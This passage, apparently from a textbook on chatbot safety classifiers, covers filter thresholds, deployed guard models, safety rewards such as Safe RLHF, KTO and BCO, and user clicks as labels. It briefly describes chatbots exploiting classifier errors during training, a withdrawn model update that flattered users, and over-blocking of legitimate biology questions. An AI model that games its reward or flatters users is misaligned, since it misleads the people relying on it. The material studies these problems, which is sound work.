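Suppose the chatbot has written "Doubling the dose is" and is choosing between "fine", with a probability of 0.70, and "risky", with 0.30. The second layer gives the text a 0.10 chance of being safe if it continues with "fine" and 0.90 if it continues with "risky". With γ = 1, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, so the probability of "fine" drops from 0.70 to 0.21. With γ = 2, it drops to 0.03.

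Arora and colleagues tested this on a small chatbot by giving it hostile Wikipedia comments as the user's messages. A separately trained classifier judged whether the replies were safe. FUDGE and PACER, two earlier steering methods, slow the chatbot down because they run a second model at each word.

| Method | Where the classifier acts | Safe replies | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | 60.7% | 0.23 |
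| Reranking | Finished candidates | 74.6% | 0.25 |
| FUDGE | Ten likeliest next words | 62.8% | 1.99 |
| PACER | Next words, then finished candidates | 73.1% | 3.73 |
| DIRECTOR | All possible next words | 90.3% | 0.32 |

In ordinary conversations, DIRECTOR's replies overlapped with human ones about as much as the original chatbot's did, so the extra safety doesn't seem to have reduced quality much.

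The automatic safety percentages are probably too high. When people judged 150 pairs of replies, they called 107 of DIRECTOR's safe (71%) and 54 of the original chatbot's (36%), a slightly larger improvement than the automatic one. They didn't judge the reranked replies. Reranking was at a disadvantage because its candidates came from beam search, which tends to produce several versions of nearly the same sentence. Independent samples like LaMDA's would have offered more choice.

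Most of DIRECTOR's lead seems to depend on letting the labels change the whole language model, so acting at every word may not be the main reason for it either. In another test, Arora and colleagues froze the language model so that the labels trained only the added layer, and the share of safe replies fell to 77.5%, not far above reranking.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a comparison of DIRECTOR and reranking based on human judgments. Crowdworkers labeled chatbots' responses as good or bad, and the researchers used those labels to apply each method to two chatbots. They then evaluated the results in new conversations by the share of good responses and an overall rating for each conversation.

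| | SeeKeR: good responses | SeeKeR: rating | BlenderBot 2: good responses | BlenderBot 2: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3% | 3.52 | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| Reranking | 53.7% | 3.55 | 36.1% | 3.00 |
| DIRECTOR | 55.5% | 3.48 | 37.8% | 3.07 |

DIRECTOR beat reranking by less than two percentage points on both chatbots. Neither method improved the ratings much, and three of the four were slightly lower than the original chatbot's. Corrections, which show what the chatbot should have done as well as that something went wrong, worked better than "bad" labels. When crowdworkers corrected a particular step, such as the search query, SeeKeR reached 56.7% good responses and a rating of 3.64. Adding DIRECTOR raised these to 59.1% and 3.73.

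These were small chatbots by today's standards, so the results are mostly of historical interest. For safety, Shuster and colleagues used a separate classifier with BlenderBot 3, because in their evaluations this was safer than training the chatbot itself to be safe, and the chatbot was just as engaging. When the classifier flagged a response, the system changed the subject. It had prewritten messages for self-harm and some medical topics, where abruptly changing the subject would be a strange way to respond to someone in trouble.

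### Choosing a threshold when unsafe responses are rare

Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is unsafe, and a filter catches 90% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are unsafe, and the filter catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe responses. So 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%.

In general,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

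where π is the share of responses that are unsafe (the base rate), r is the recall, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of safe responses that the filter flags. The same filter looks very different as the base rate changes.

| Unsafe responses | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Test sets often contain about as many unsafe examples as safe ones, so most of the flags from a filter with 99% precision in testing can be wrong once it is in use. If 1 in 1,000 responses is unsafe, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the flags to be right.

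OpenAI says of detecting users in distress that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, the filter in the example would be right in about 4% of its flags for suicidal thoughts or intent and about 1% of its flags for psychosis or mania.

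Low precision can still be acceptable. At 8%, the filter blocks about 11 safe responses for every unsafe one it stops, which is a good bargain if an unsafe response does more than 11 times as much harm as a needless block. The same reasoning gives a threshold. If sending an unsafe response is k times as bad as withholding a safe one, the system should block whenever the probability of being unsafe exceeds

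1 / (1 + k).

The threshold is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.10 for k = 9 and 0.01 for k = 99. A developer who chose k = 9 for medical advice would block reply C, which scored 0.35. This would be reasonable if the classifier were calibrated. But the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested were mostly overconfident, so a developer would need to check a model's probabilities before applying the formula.

Another approach is to set the threshold by how many false alarms users will tolerate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In several versions, the researchers set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Hardly anyone in it is trying to build a weapon, so they could treat nearly every flag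 as a false alarm without labelling anything. This wouldn't work for rudeness or bad medical advice, which are common enough that many of the flags would be correct.

A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose a first classifier sends 10,000 of the 100,000 responses to a second, including 99 of the 100 unsafe ones. The second classifier, which is the filter from the example, catches 89 of the 99 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,901 safe responses, so its precision is 47% instead of 8%. This assumes the two classifiers make independent mistakes. In practice, the safe responses that the first classifier sends on are the confusing ones, so the second will probably wrongly flag more than 1% of them.

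OpenAI and Anthropic both screen content in two stages. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, then has a slower model reason about it. In one of Anthropic's systems, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one that costs three times as much to run. Together they cost about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as running the larger one on everything.

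### Filters in use in 2025 and 2026

An input filter reads the user's message before the chatbot answers. Llama Guard 4, a guard model for text and images, can filter either messages or responses. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the description released with the model in 2025, input filtering stops harmful material earliest, but output filtering gives the chatbot a chance to answer a dangerous message safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but also caused more refusals. For the user with the headache, an input filter might block the question about doubling the dose before the chatbot could write reply C.

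Output filters also differ in when they act. Most chatbots display text as they generate it, so a filter that waits for the full response forces the developer to either delay the text or remove it after the user has seen it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents one version that classifies the whole text and another, called Stream, that checks each token as it appears. Stream is slightly less accurate because it classifies text before the sentence is complete. A developer can also choose a strict mode, which treats the middle category "controversial" as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each test set, but a developer can't know in advance which mode will do better on new conversations.

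Anthropic's classifier reads the user's message, then reads the response alongside it as the chatbot writes. The latest version starts with a linear probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing. LaMDA reuses its own computation in a similar way. The probe is trained on scores averaged over several consecutive tokens, so one odd word is less likely to trigger it. Only exchanges the probe flags as suspicious go on to a larger classifier, and the whole system uses less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier that Cunningham and colleagues started with.

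OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes as input a policy written by the developer and the text to be judged. OpenAI tested it against several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. A model that is right 95% of the time on each of five policies would score 77% on this test if its errors were independent. This score combines misses and false alarms, so a developer can't use it to set a threshold.

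Meta and HaloGuard's developers publish the two kinds of error separately.

| Filter and material | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, responses in English | 31% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4, responses in seven other languages | 57% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4, responses to messages with one image | 59% | 9% |
| HaloGuard (smaller version), requests in English | 9.5% | 4.3% |
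| HaloGuard (smaller version), requests in Indic languages | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| HaloGuard (smaller version), requests in Southeast Asian languages | 8.7% | 62.7% |

If Llama Guard 4 had the same error rates on a chatbot's responses as on Meta's English test, and one response in 1,000 were unsafe, only 0.6% of its flags would be correct. That share should be higher in real conversations, because Meta's test covers 13 categories of harm and most of what people discuss with a chatbot is unrelated to any of them.

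The two filters make opposite errors outside English. Llama Guard 4 misses more than half of the unsafe responses, while HaloGuard flags about two-thirds of the safe requests in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. An early version of HaloGuard, trained on translations of harmful requests but not of harmless ones, had an extreme form of this bias. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Its developers then added harmless translations, which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

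The miss rates of the two filters aren't comparable, because one judges responses and the other requests. HaloGuard's developers ran several filters on the same seven sets of requests. The average F1 was 0.759 for Llama Guard 4, 0.862 for the largest Qwen3Guard and 0.909 for the smaller HaloGuard. Llama Guard 4's F1 ranged from 0.513 on ToxicChat to 0.980 on a set of simple, plainly dangerous requests. HaloGuard's developers were testing their own product, and, as Meta points out, competing filters typically follow different policies.

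Meta's own policy has a single category that forbids both specialised medical advice and responses that present a dangerous activity as safe. In the headache example, reply C arguably breaks the rule on medical advice, and reply B clearly breaks the rule on dangerous activities. A health service that switched the category off to allow reply C would also allow reply B.

Anthropic's filter has the lowest published flag rate of these. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Even if every flag were a mistake, its false-positive rate would be about 0.05%. Its task is also much narrower than Llama Guard 4's, since few ordinary conversations resemble a request for help with a weapon.

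A low flag rate doesn't show how many dangerous responses get through. Miss rates measured on ordinary test sets can be too low, because some people try hard to get past filters. Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend more than 1,700 hours trying to get past a filter. No tester found a single approach that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected chatbot's.

### What it costs to block harmless responses

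False alarms add up over a conversation. If errors are independent, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will interrupt 18% of harmless conversations with 20 chatbot responses. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.05% would reduce that to 1%.

False positives also affect some users more than others. A 4.3% false-positive rate in English is a nuisance, but the same filter might make a chatbot close to unusable in Hindi. People whose work resembles misuse are also blocked more often. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, its classifiers blocked many legitimate questions about biology. Anthropic says it expected this and accepted it because misuse of the model in biology could be catastrophic.

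The argument holds if k is in the millions, because the formula for the threshold then justifies blocking almost any response with a trace of risk. But k depends on how much a particular response would help someone who meant harm, and for most questions about biology that is very little. Blocking responses also does harm, such as delaying medical research. Developers rarely see this harm because a biologist who doesn't get an answer usually goes elsewhere, whereas an unsafe response may end up in the news.

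Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Some of the requests it stopped blocking may have been classifier errors, and others may have broken a rule that Anthropic then relaxed, so the percentage doesn't distinguish a more accurate classifier from a more permissive policy.

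The replacement for a blocked response matters as much as the number of blocks. Anthropic sent blocked biology requests to a less capable model, which makes very little difference to a student with a textbook question but more to a researcher at the edge of the field. A useful replacement also justifies a lower threshold, because it makes false alarms less harmful. If the replacement is half as useful as the original response, the user loses half as much as they would with no replacement, and k doubles.

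Users should be able to tell when a filter has acted. Otherwise, a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the chatbot failed or a filter caused it, so the developer is unlikely to hear about false positives. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would make visible a set of Fable 5 safeguards that limited help with developing advanced language models. A spokesperson said the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

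## Using the classifier as a reward in training

Unlike a filter, a reward changes the chatbot itself, so the chatbot learns whatever scores well, even if raters never meant to encourage it.

### How a reward changes the chatbot

Suppose the chatbot answers the user with the headache with reply A (sympathy) 50% of the time, reply B (double the dose) 30% of the time and reply C (stay within the packet dose, see a doctor) 20% of the time. If the reward is the classifier's probability that a reply is safe, the rewards are 0.97, 0.10 and 0.65, with an average of 0.645. Training commonly compares each reward with the average. At first it makes A more likely and B less likely, and hardly affects C, whose reward is close to the average. But as B becomes rare, the average rises above 0.65, and training starts to make C less likely too.

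Developers usually limit such changes with a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability = original probability × e^(reward/β) / Z,

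where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Reply | Reward | Original chatbot | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sympathy only | 0.97 | 50% | 65% | 98% |
| B: doubling the dose is fine | 0.10 | 30% | 16% | 0.01% |
| C: stay within the packet dose, see a doctor | 0.65 | 20% | 19% | 2% |

With the strong penalty, the user still gets the dangerous advice 16% of the time. The weak penalty almost eliminates the dangerous advice, but it also almost eliminates the best reply. For a filter, the classifier only has to put A and C on the same side of the threshold, but in training it also matters which of them scores higher.

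### Sparrow

Glaese and colleagues avoided rewarding safety alone when they trained Sparrow. They combined the classifier that predicts whether a response breaks a given rule with a preference model, trained on raters' comparisons. The reward was

preference score + average rule score − penalties for length and bad formatting,

where a higher rule score means that Sparrow is more likely to have followed the rule.

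Averaging the rule scores gives each rule little weight. With 23 rules, each scored from 0 to 1, a response that clearly breaks one rule loses only 1/23, or about 0.04, before any rescaling. It could still get more reward than a response that breaks no rules if the preference model scores it slightly higher.

Even so, Sparrow broke the rules in only 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it break them. According to DeepMind (2022), the original chatbot broke them roughly three times as often, which would be about a quarter of the time. Training accounts for only part of the improvement, because Sparrow also used the two models to choose each answer from eight candidates.

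However, some biases about groups of people grew. Glaese and colleagues gave Sparrow questions that didn't contain enough information to answer, so the right response was "I don't know". Sparrow chose answers that fitted stereotypes, such as ones about age or disability, more often than the original chatbot did. This seems to be partly because it had become less likely to say it didn't know. The rules forbade stereotypes, but raters who judge one conversation at a time can easily miss such a pattern.

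### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, set a limit on harm instead of giving safety a fixed weight against helpfulness, and made the chatbot as helpful as possible within that limit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Dai and colleagues used the two-stage labelling method from BeaverTails, which combines safety labels with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ji and colleagues give the example of a question about making methamphetamine, where accurate step-by-step instructions would rank high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. Separate rankings also made raters more consistent. Dai and colleagues' raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but on only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

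The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels together train a cost model, which gives each response a cost C. For a pair in which raters ranked response 1 as more harmful than response 2, the loss is

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − [ln σ(s₁C₁) + ln σ(s₂C₂)],

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term pushes the more harmful response's cost above the other's. The second pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

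If reply B has a cost of 2 and reply C a cost of −1, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.44. If both costs rose by 3, the first term would stay the same, but the second would rise to 2.13 because the harmless reply C would now have a positive cost. The labels therefore set zero as the dividing line between harmful and harmless replies, which comparisons alone can't do.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Since training can't guarantee that, Dai and colleagues limited the average:

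maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0.

A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give some harmful responses. If 90 responses have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which meets the limit of 0 that applies when d = 0. Dai and colleagues used d = 0 in the first round of training and d = 3 in the next two, so the average cost then had to be −3 or lower, which would rule out this mixture.

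To enforce the limit, training maximises

average reward − λ × (average cost + d),

and adjusts the weight λ as it goes:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ × (average cost + d).

In the first round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.01. At those values, an average cost of 2 raises λ by about 2% in one step, and an average cost of −1 lowers it by about 1%. The penalty grows while the chatbot exceeds the limit and shrinks once the chatbot is within it, which leaves more room to improve helpfulness.

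Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, in three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original chatbot's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Based on ratings calculated from people's comparisons, the final version would be expected to beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The tests used conversations with a single question and answer, and the researchers compiled the questions themselves.

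A fixed weight on cost worked less well than an adjustable one. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Low values (0.01 and 0.5) and high ones (5 and above) improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable weight when GPT-4 judged the responses. Replacing the cost model with an ordinary safety classifier reduced harm much less, possibly because the comparisons used to train the cost model show which of two harmful responses is worse, so training can reward the chatbot for partial improvements.

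### Should harmless responses have different costs?

Replies A and C are both harmless, but if raters rank A as more harmless, the comparison pushes C's cost up. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this can give a harmless response a positive cost, as if it were harmful. They reason that the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels because five responses have five labels but form ten pairs.

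In their example, one safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9, and raters consistently rank a second safe response as more harmful. With two comparison terms for every label term, the loss is lowest when the second response has a cost of about 0.1, which is above zero and therefore counts as harmful.

Dai and colleagues' loss differs from the example because every comparison includes the labels of both responses, so the label terms grow as fast as the comparison terms. If each comparison adds one label term for the second response, the loss is lowest when that response's cost is −0.45, which is still on the safe side. In real training, the first response's cost could also fall, allowing both costs to be well below zero.

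The objection is stronger against the limit on average cost. In the later rounds of Safe RLHF, the average had to be −3 or lower, so a reply with a cost of −1 counted against the chatbot even though its label was "safe". If reply C has a cost of −1 and reply A a cost of −4, the limit favors the sympathy in A over the useful advice in C during training.

Pandit and colleagues propose training the cost model only on yes-or-no labels, with the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier. Each response then gets a cost between 0 and 1, and two clearly safe responses can both score close to 0. They also replace the adjustable weight with a fixed one:

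maximise average reward − λ × max(average cost − limit, 0).

The penalty is zero when the average classifier score is within the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best solution exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. This bound can be loose. With R = 10 and λ = 30, the average could exceed the limit by 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound also applies only to the classifier's scores, so it doesn't cover harm that the classifier misses.

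In one test, Pandit and colleagues applied both cost models to 1,000 responses from a chatbot trained with Safe RLHF. The new model classified 786 as safe, and experts confirmed 714 of those. The Safe RLHF cost model classified only 94 as safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute the low number to that model's sensitivity to alarming words. For example, it flagged a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the reply mentioned lockpicks. But in Dai and colleagues' own tests, the cost models classified 85–96% of responses correctly. The two sets of results are so far apart that differences in the prompts or the set-up probably explain some of the gap.

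People also compared chatbots trained by the two methods on 1,172 prompts. The new chatbot won 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model, its training data and the penalty at once, and they acknowledge they haven't separated the effects. Dai and colleagues' result with an ordinary classifier suggests keeping comparisons. The evidence for dropping them is therefore weak, though it seems sensible to stop rewarding a chatbot for making safe responses even safer.

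### Training directly on good and bad labels

Sparrow and Safe RLHF need separate models to score responses, and the chatbot has to write new responses throughout training. Simpler methods use a stored set of responses that people have labelled good or bad. They give each response the score

r = ln(chatbot's probability of writing it / original chatbot's probability of writing it).

If training makes each word of a 100-word reply 10% more likely, then r = 100 × ln 1.1 ≈ 9.5. Training pushes r up for good responses and down for bad ones, so the chatbot also serves as the classifier.

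KTO is short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Its loss is

w(good) × [1 − σ(β(r − z))] for a good response, and

w(bad) × [1 − σ(β(z − r))] for a bad one.

The reference point z is an estimate of how far the chatbot as a whole has moved from the original. Crudely raising the probability of good responses also raises z, which cancels the benefit. With β = 0.1, z = 0 and a weight of 1, the loss for the 100-word reply falls from 0.50 to 0.28 if its label is "good".

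KTO learns little from responses whose scores strongly contradict their labels. If a response is labelled good but σ gives it only 0.10, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.90, while that of KTO's loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, leaving aside the constant β. The smaller slope helps if the label is wrong. If the label is right but the response is hard to learn from, KTO may fail to learn from it, as Ethayarajh and colleagues point out.

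The weights handle unequal numbers of good and bad responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that

1 ≤ w(good) × number of good / (w(bad) × number of bad) ≤ 1.5.

With 1,000 good responses and 10,000 bad ones, each good response would count 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. The paper suggests giving the bad responses more total weight than the good ones when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic replies.

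The usual method for training on comparisons is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry model to the difference between the r scores of the preferred and rejected responses. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split comparisons into separate good and bad examples, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. For one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples.

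Another test used only one response to each message, so no pairs remained. GPT-4 preferred the KTO-trained chatbot's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO-trained chatbot, although KTO used 72% less data. The margins of error overlap, so this is better evidence that pairs are unnecessary than that KTO is superior. The labels still came from comparisons, and yes-or-no labels from raters who saw only one response might have given different results.

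Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, explain why such labels can do the work of comparisons. They use the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with r as the classifier's score. For any good and bad response to the same message,

−ln σ(r(good) − r(bad)) < −ln σ(r(good)) − ln σ(−r(bad)).

The left side is DPO's loss and the right side is the classifier's, so when the classifier's loss is low, DPO's loss is at least as low.

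The guarantee is weak if both scores shift in the same direction. If the good response scores 1 and the bad one scores −1, DPO's loss is 0.13 and the classifier's is 0.63. If they score 4 and 2, DPO's loss is the same, but the classifier's is 2.14. Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) corrects this by subtracting the midpoint between the average good score and the average bad score from each score. Here the midpoint is 3, so 4 and 2 become 1 and −1.

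BCO also allows for good and bad labels that come from different kinds of request. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most good labels will be on writing and most bad ones on code, and training may teach it to avoid the style of coding answers in general. BCO multiplies the loss on each bad response by

P(good label | user's message) / P(bad label | user's message),

which a small separate classifier estimates from the message alone. If 80% of writing requests and 20% of coding requests get good labels, a bad piece of writing counts four times and a bad piece of code a quarter. This makes the two sets of examples comparable, but it also gives the least weight to the chatbot's most common failures. BCO averages the losses on good and bad responses separately, so the larger group doesn't dominate just because of its size.

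The version of BCO with only the midpoint correction did about as well as DPO on paired data. Jung and colleagues then simulated users' clicks by labeling responses with the top helpfulness score as good and all others as bad. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on these labels with the plain classifier loss beat GPT-3.5's answers 12.2% of the time. The rate was 13.8% with only the midpoint correction, 14.8% with only the reweighting, and 16.2% with both.

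KTO did worse here than in the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues. On one paired dataset it gained about half as much as DPO, and on two of the three sets of imitation clicks it did not improve the smaller model. The comparison may be unfair to KTO, because Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every method, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues say that KTO usually works best with a rate 2 to 10 times as high as DPO's. Both sets of results support training without pairs, but the better method seems to depend on the model, the data and the settings.

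### When the chatbot exploits the classifier's mistakes

A small number of errors can do a lot of damage if they are at the top of the classifier's ranking. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's candidate responses are bad, but the classifier scores them above every good one. If the system sends a random candidate, the user gets a bad response 1% of the time. If it sends the highest-scoring of n candidates, the user gets a bad one whenever at least one candidate is bad, which has probability

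1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance that the highest-scoring one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 256 | 92% |

This classifier misjudges only one in 100 random responses, so it would seem excellent in a test on them, but when users receive the highest-scoring of 64 candidates, it misjudges almost half of the responses they see. Most real errors are less extreme because a bad response usually outscores only some of the good ones, so the risk grows more slowly with the number of candidates.

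Training can shift the chatbot's responses further than choosing among candidates can. If bad responses earn a reward 1 higher than good ones, the formula for the best possible result gives a share of bad responses of 2.7% with a penalty strength of β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits what the chatbot can learn when the classifier is right.

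Training also leaves behind errors that the classifier can't detect. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's responses are unsafe and the classifier recognises nine in ten of them. If training eliminated every response the classifier recognises as unsafe, about 1% of the remaining responses would be unsafe, and the classifier would miss all of them. A developer who measured safety with the same classifier would find an unsafe rate of zero.

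Pandit and colleagues' figures show a milder version of this. Their cost model passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the chatbot it had helped to train. Experts judged 56 of those unsafe and the other 842 safe. At most 158 of the 1,000 were therefore unsafe, and the classifier missed at least 35% of the unsafe responses. This doesn't prove that training caused the misses, because the classifier also passed 72 unsafe responses from the Safe RLHF chatbot.

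The evidence is clearer that pushing one score too far harms other qualities. When Pandit and colleagues set their fixed weight to 30, every response passed the cost model, but many became much less helpful. Dai and colleagues saw a similar loss with high fixed weights. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update from a very widely used chatbot because it flattered people. The update had included a reward based on users' clicks.

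One defence is to avoid always taking the top score. Pandit and colleagues describe a "soft" method that chooses among candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(k × score). Suppose one of 64 candidates is bad and scores 0.99, while the rest score 0.95. Taking the top score always selects the bad one, but the soft method with k = 10 selects it only 2.3% of the time. However, the soft method also gives little advantage to a good response with a small lead.

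In Safe RLHF, raters labelled responses from the latest chatbot after each round of training, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on those labels. New labels can correct classifier mistakes that the previous round of training had exploited. But the labelling may get harder, because the obvious failures disappear first. The cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the second and third.

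Developers also need to measure the result with something other than the classifier that provided the reward. Pandit and colleagues used their own cost model to score responses to 120 prompts designed to get around safety rules. It rated 106 of their chatbot's responses safe, compared with 22 of the Safe RLHF chatbot's. When people compared the two chatbots on a broader set of prompts, Pandit and colleagues' chatbot won only 59% of the time on harmlessness. The different prompts may explain some of that contrast, but only the human comparison could have revealed harm that the cost model overlooks.

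## Using users' clicks as labels

A chatbot's users produce yes-or-no labels when they click a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These clicks cost the developer almost nothing and come from the people who rely on the chatbot. But they don't measure the same thing as a rater's answers, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the difference.

### What a click means

A rater answers a question that the developer wrote, but a user who clicks thumbs-down has no instructions and may mean that the response was false, rude, too long or just unwelcome. In the headache example, a user who hopes to hear that a double dose is fine might give reply B a thumbs-up and reply C a thumbs-down. Both clicks would be sincere, but a developer who treated them as safety labels would mislabel both replies.

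*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) exam's how users interpret thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The researchers, working with eBay, reviewed 32 products that collect feedback on AI features, had 24 eBay employees assess some of the designs, and tested a prototype on 13 eBay buyers and sellers. Each of the 13 imagined a problem with an AI feature and showed how they would report it. They readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant responses. For problems that seemed more serious, such as potential harm, some looked for a "report" option or customer support instead, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. The 13 participants also disagreed about whether the thumbs below a response referred to that response or to the whole feature.

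Thirteen people are too few to show how common these interpretations are. But if many users report dangerous advice somewhere else, the worst responses will be missing from the thumbs-down data. Frik and colleagues recommend a separate "Report a problem" option and a short list of reasons that appears after the click, such as "Offensive or biased". A reason makes the click more like a rater's answer to a specific question, though only some users will give one.

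### Who clicks

Most responses get no reaction. Users of BlenderBot 3 gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 5–6% of its messages, according to *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022). In the chat tool for programmers described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the figure was 0.6% of turns. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports hearts on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's general assistant, Meta AI.

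A missing click is therefore not a "no". *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) adds that responses differ in how likely they are to draw a reaction at all. If only satisfied users give hearts,

P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(heart | satisfied),

and the second factor can outweigh the first, as in this invented example.

| Subject | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who give a heart | Hearts per 10,000 responses |
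|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions | 90% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Friendly chat | 60% | 2% | 120 |

A classifier that treats every response without a heart as a 0 would learn to score friendly chat above the answers about tax, even though more users were satisfied with the tax answers. The 20-fold difference in clicking is realistic. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites differences of 10 to 30 times between groups of prompts in deployed systems.

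Opinions also affect who clicks. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) points out that people with a neutral view of a product use feedback buttons less than satisfied or dissatisfied people do. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, and 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. Out of 10,000 responses, 90 get a thumbs-up and 50 get a thumbs-down, so the approval rate among clicks is 64% instead of 90%. Weighting each subject by its share of all conversations would not correct this, because satisfied and dissatisfied users click at different rates within every subject.

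Changes over time are more informative. If satisfaction fell to 80% and clicking habits stayed the same, approval among clicks would fall to 44%. The developer would overestimate the drop but would correctly conclude that satisfaction had fallen.

### Early work on filling in the missing labels

Shi and colleagues tried to predict the clicks that users hadn't made. They took about 39,000 chatbot messages that crowdworkers had labelled good or bad, kept the labels on a fifth of the training messages, and trained a "satisfaction classifier" to label the rest. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and on bad messages) was about 75% when given the conversation and the response, and about 95% when also given the user's next message.

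That improvement depended on the data, because the crowdworkers had to explain what was wrong after every bad response. On real conversations with BlenderBot 3, where users didn't have to do this, adding the next message to the classifier's input raised its balanced F1 only from 0.65 to 0.71. The next message also arrives too late for an output filter to use, although it can help label old conversations for training.

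Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, derived labels from users' replies rather than clicks, using 3.1 million BlenderBot messages. The labels included whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 20 words, and whether it had at least five words and expressed joy. The researchers trained a classifier on each kind of label and used it to choose among 20 candidate responses. Crowdworkers compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to check them for unwanted behaviour.

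| Label used to choose responses | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The first label may have produced the highest share of controversial responses because provocative remarks can get replies. Each percentage seems to come from about 200 responses, so the increases could be partly chance. Controversial responses fell by half with the joy label, which is a clearer change.

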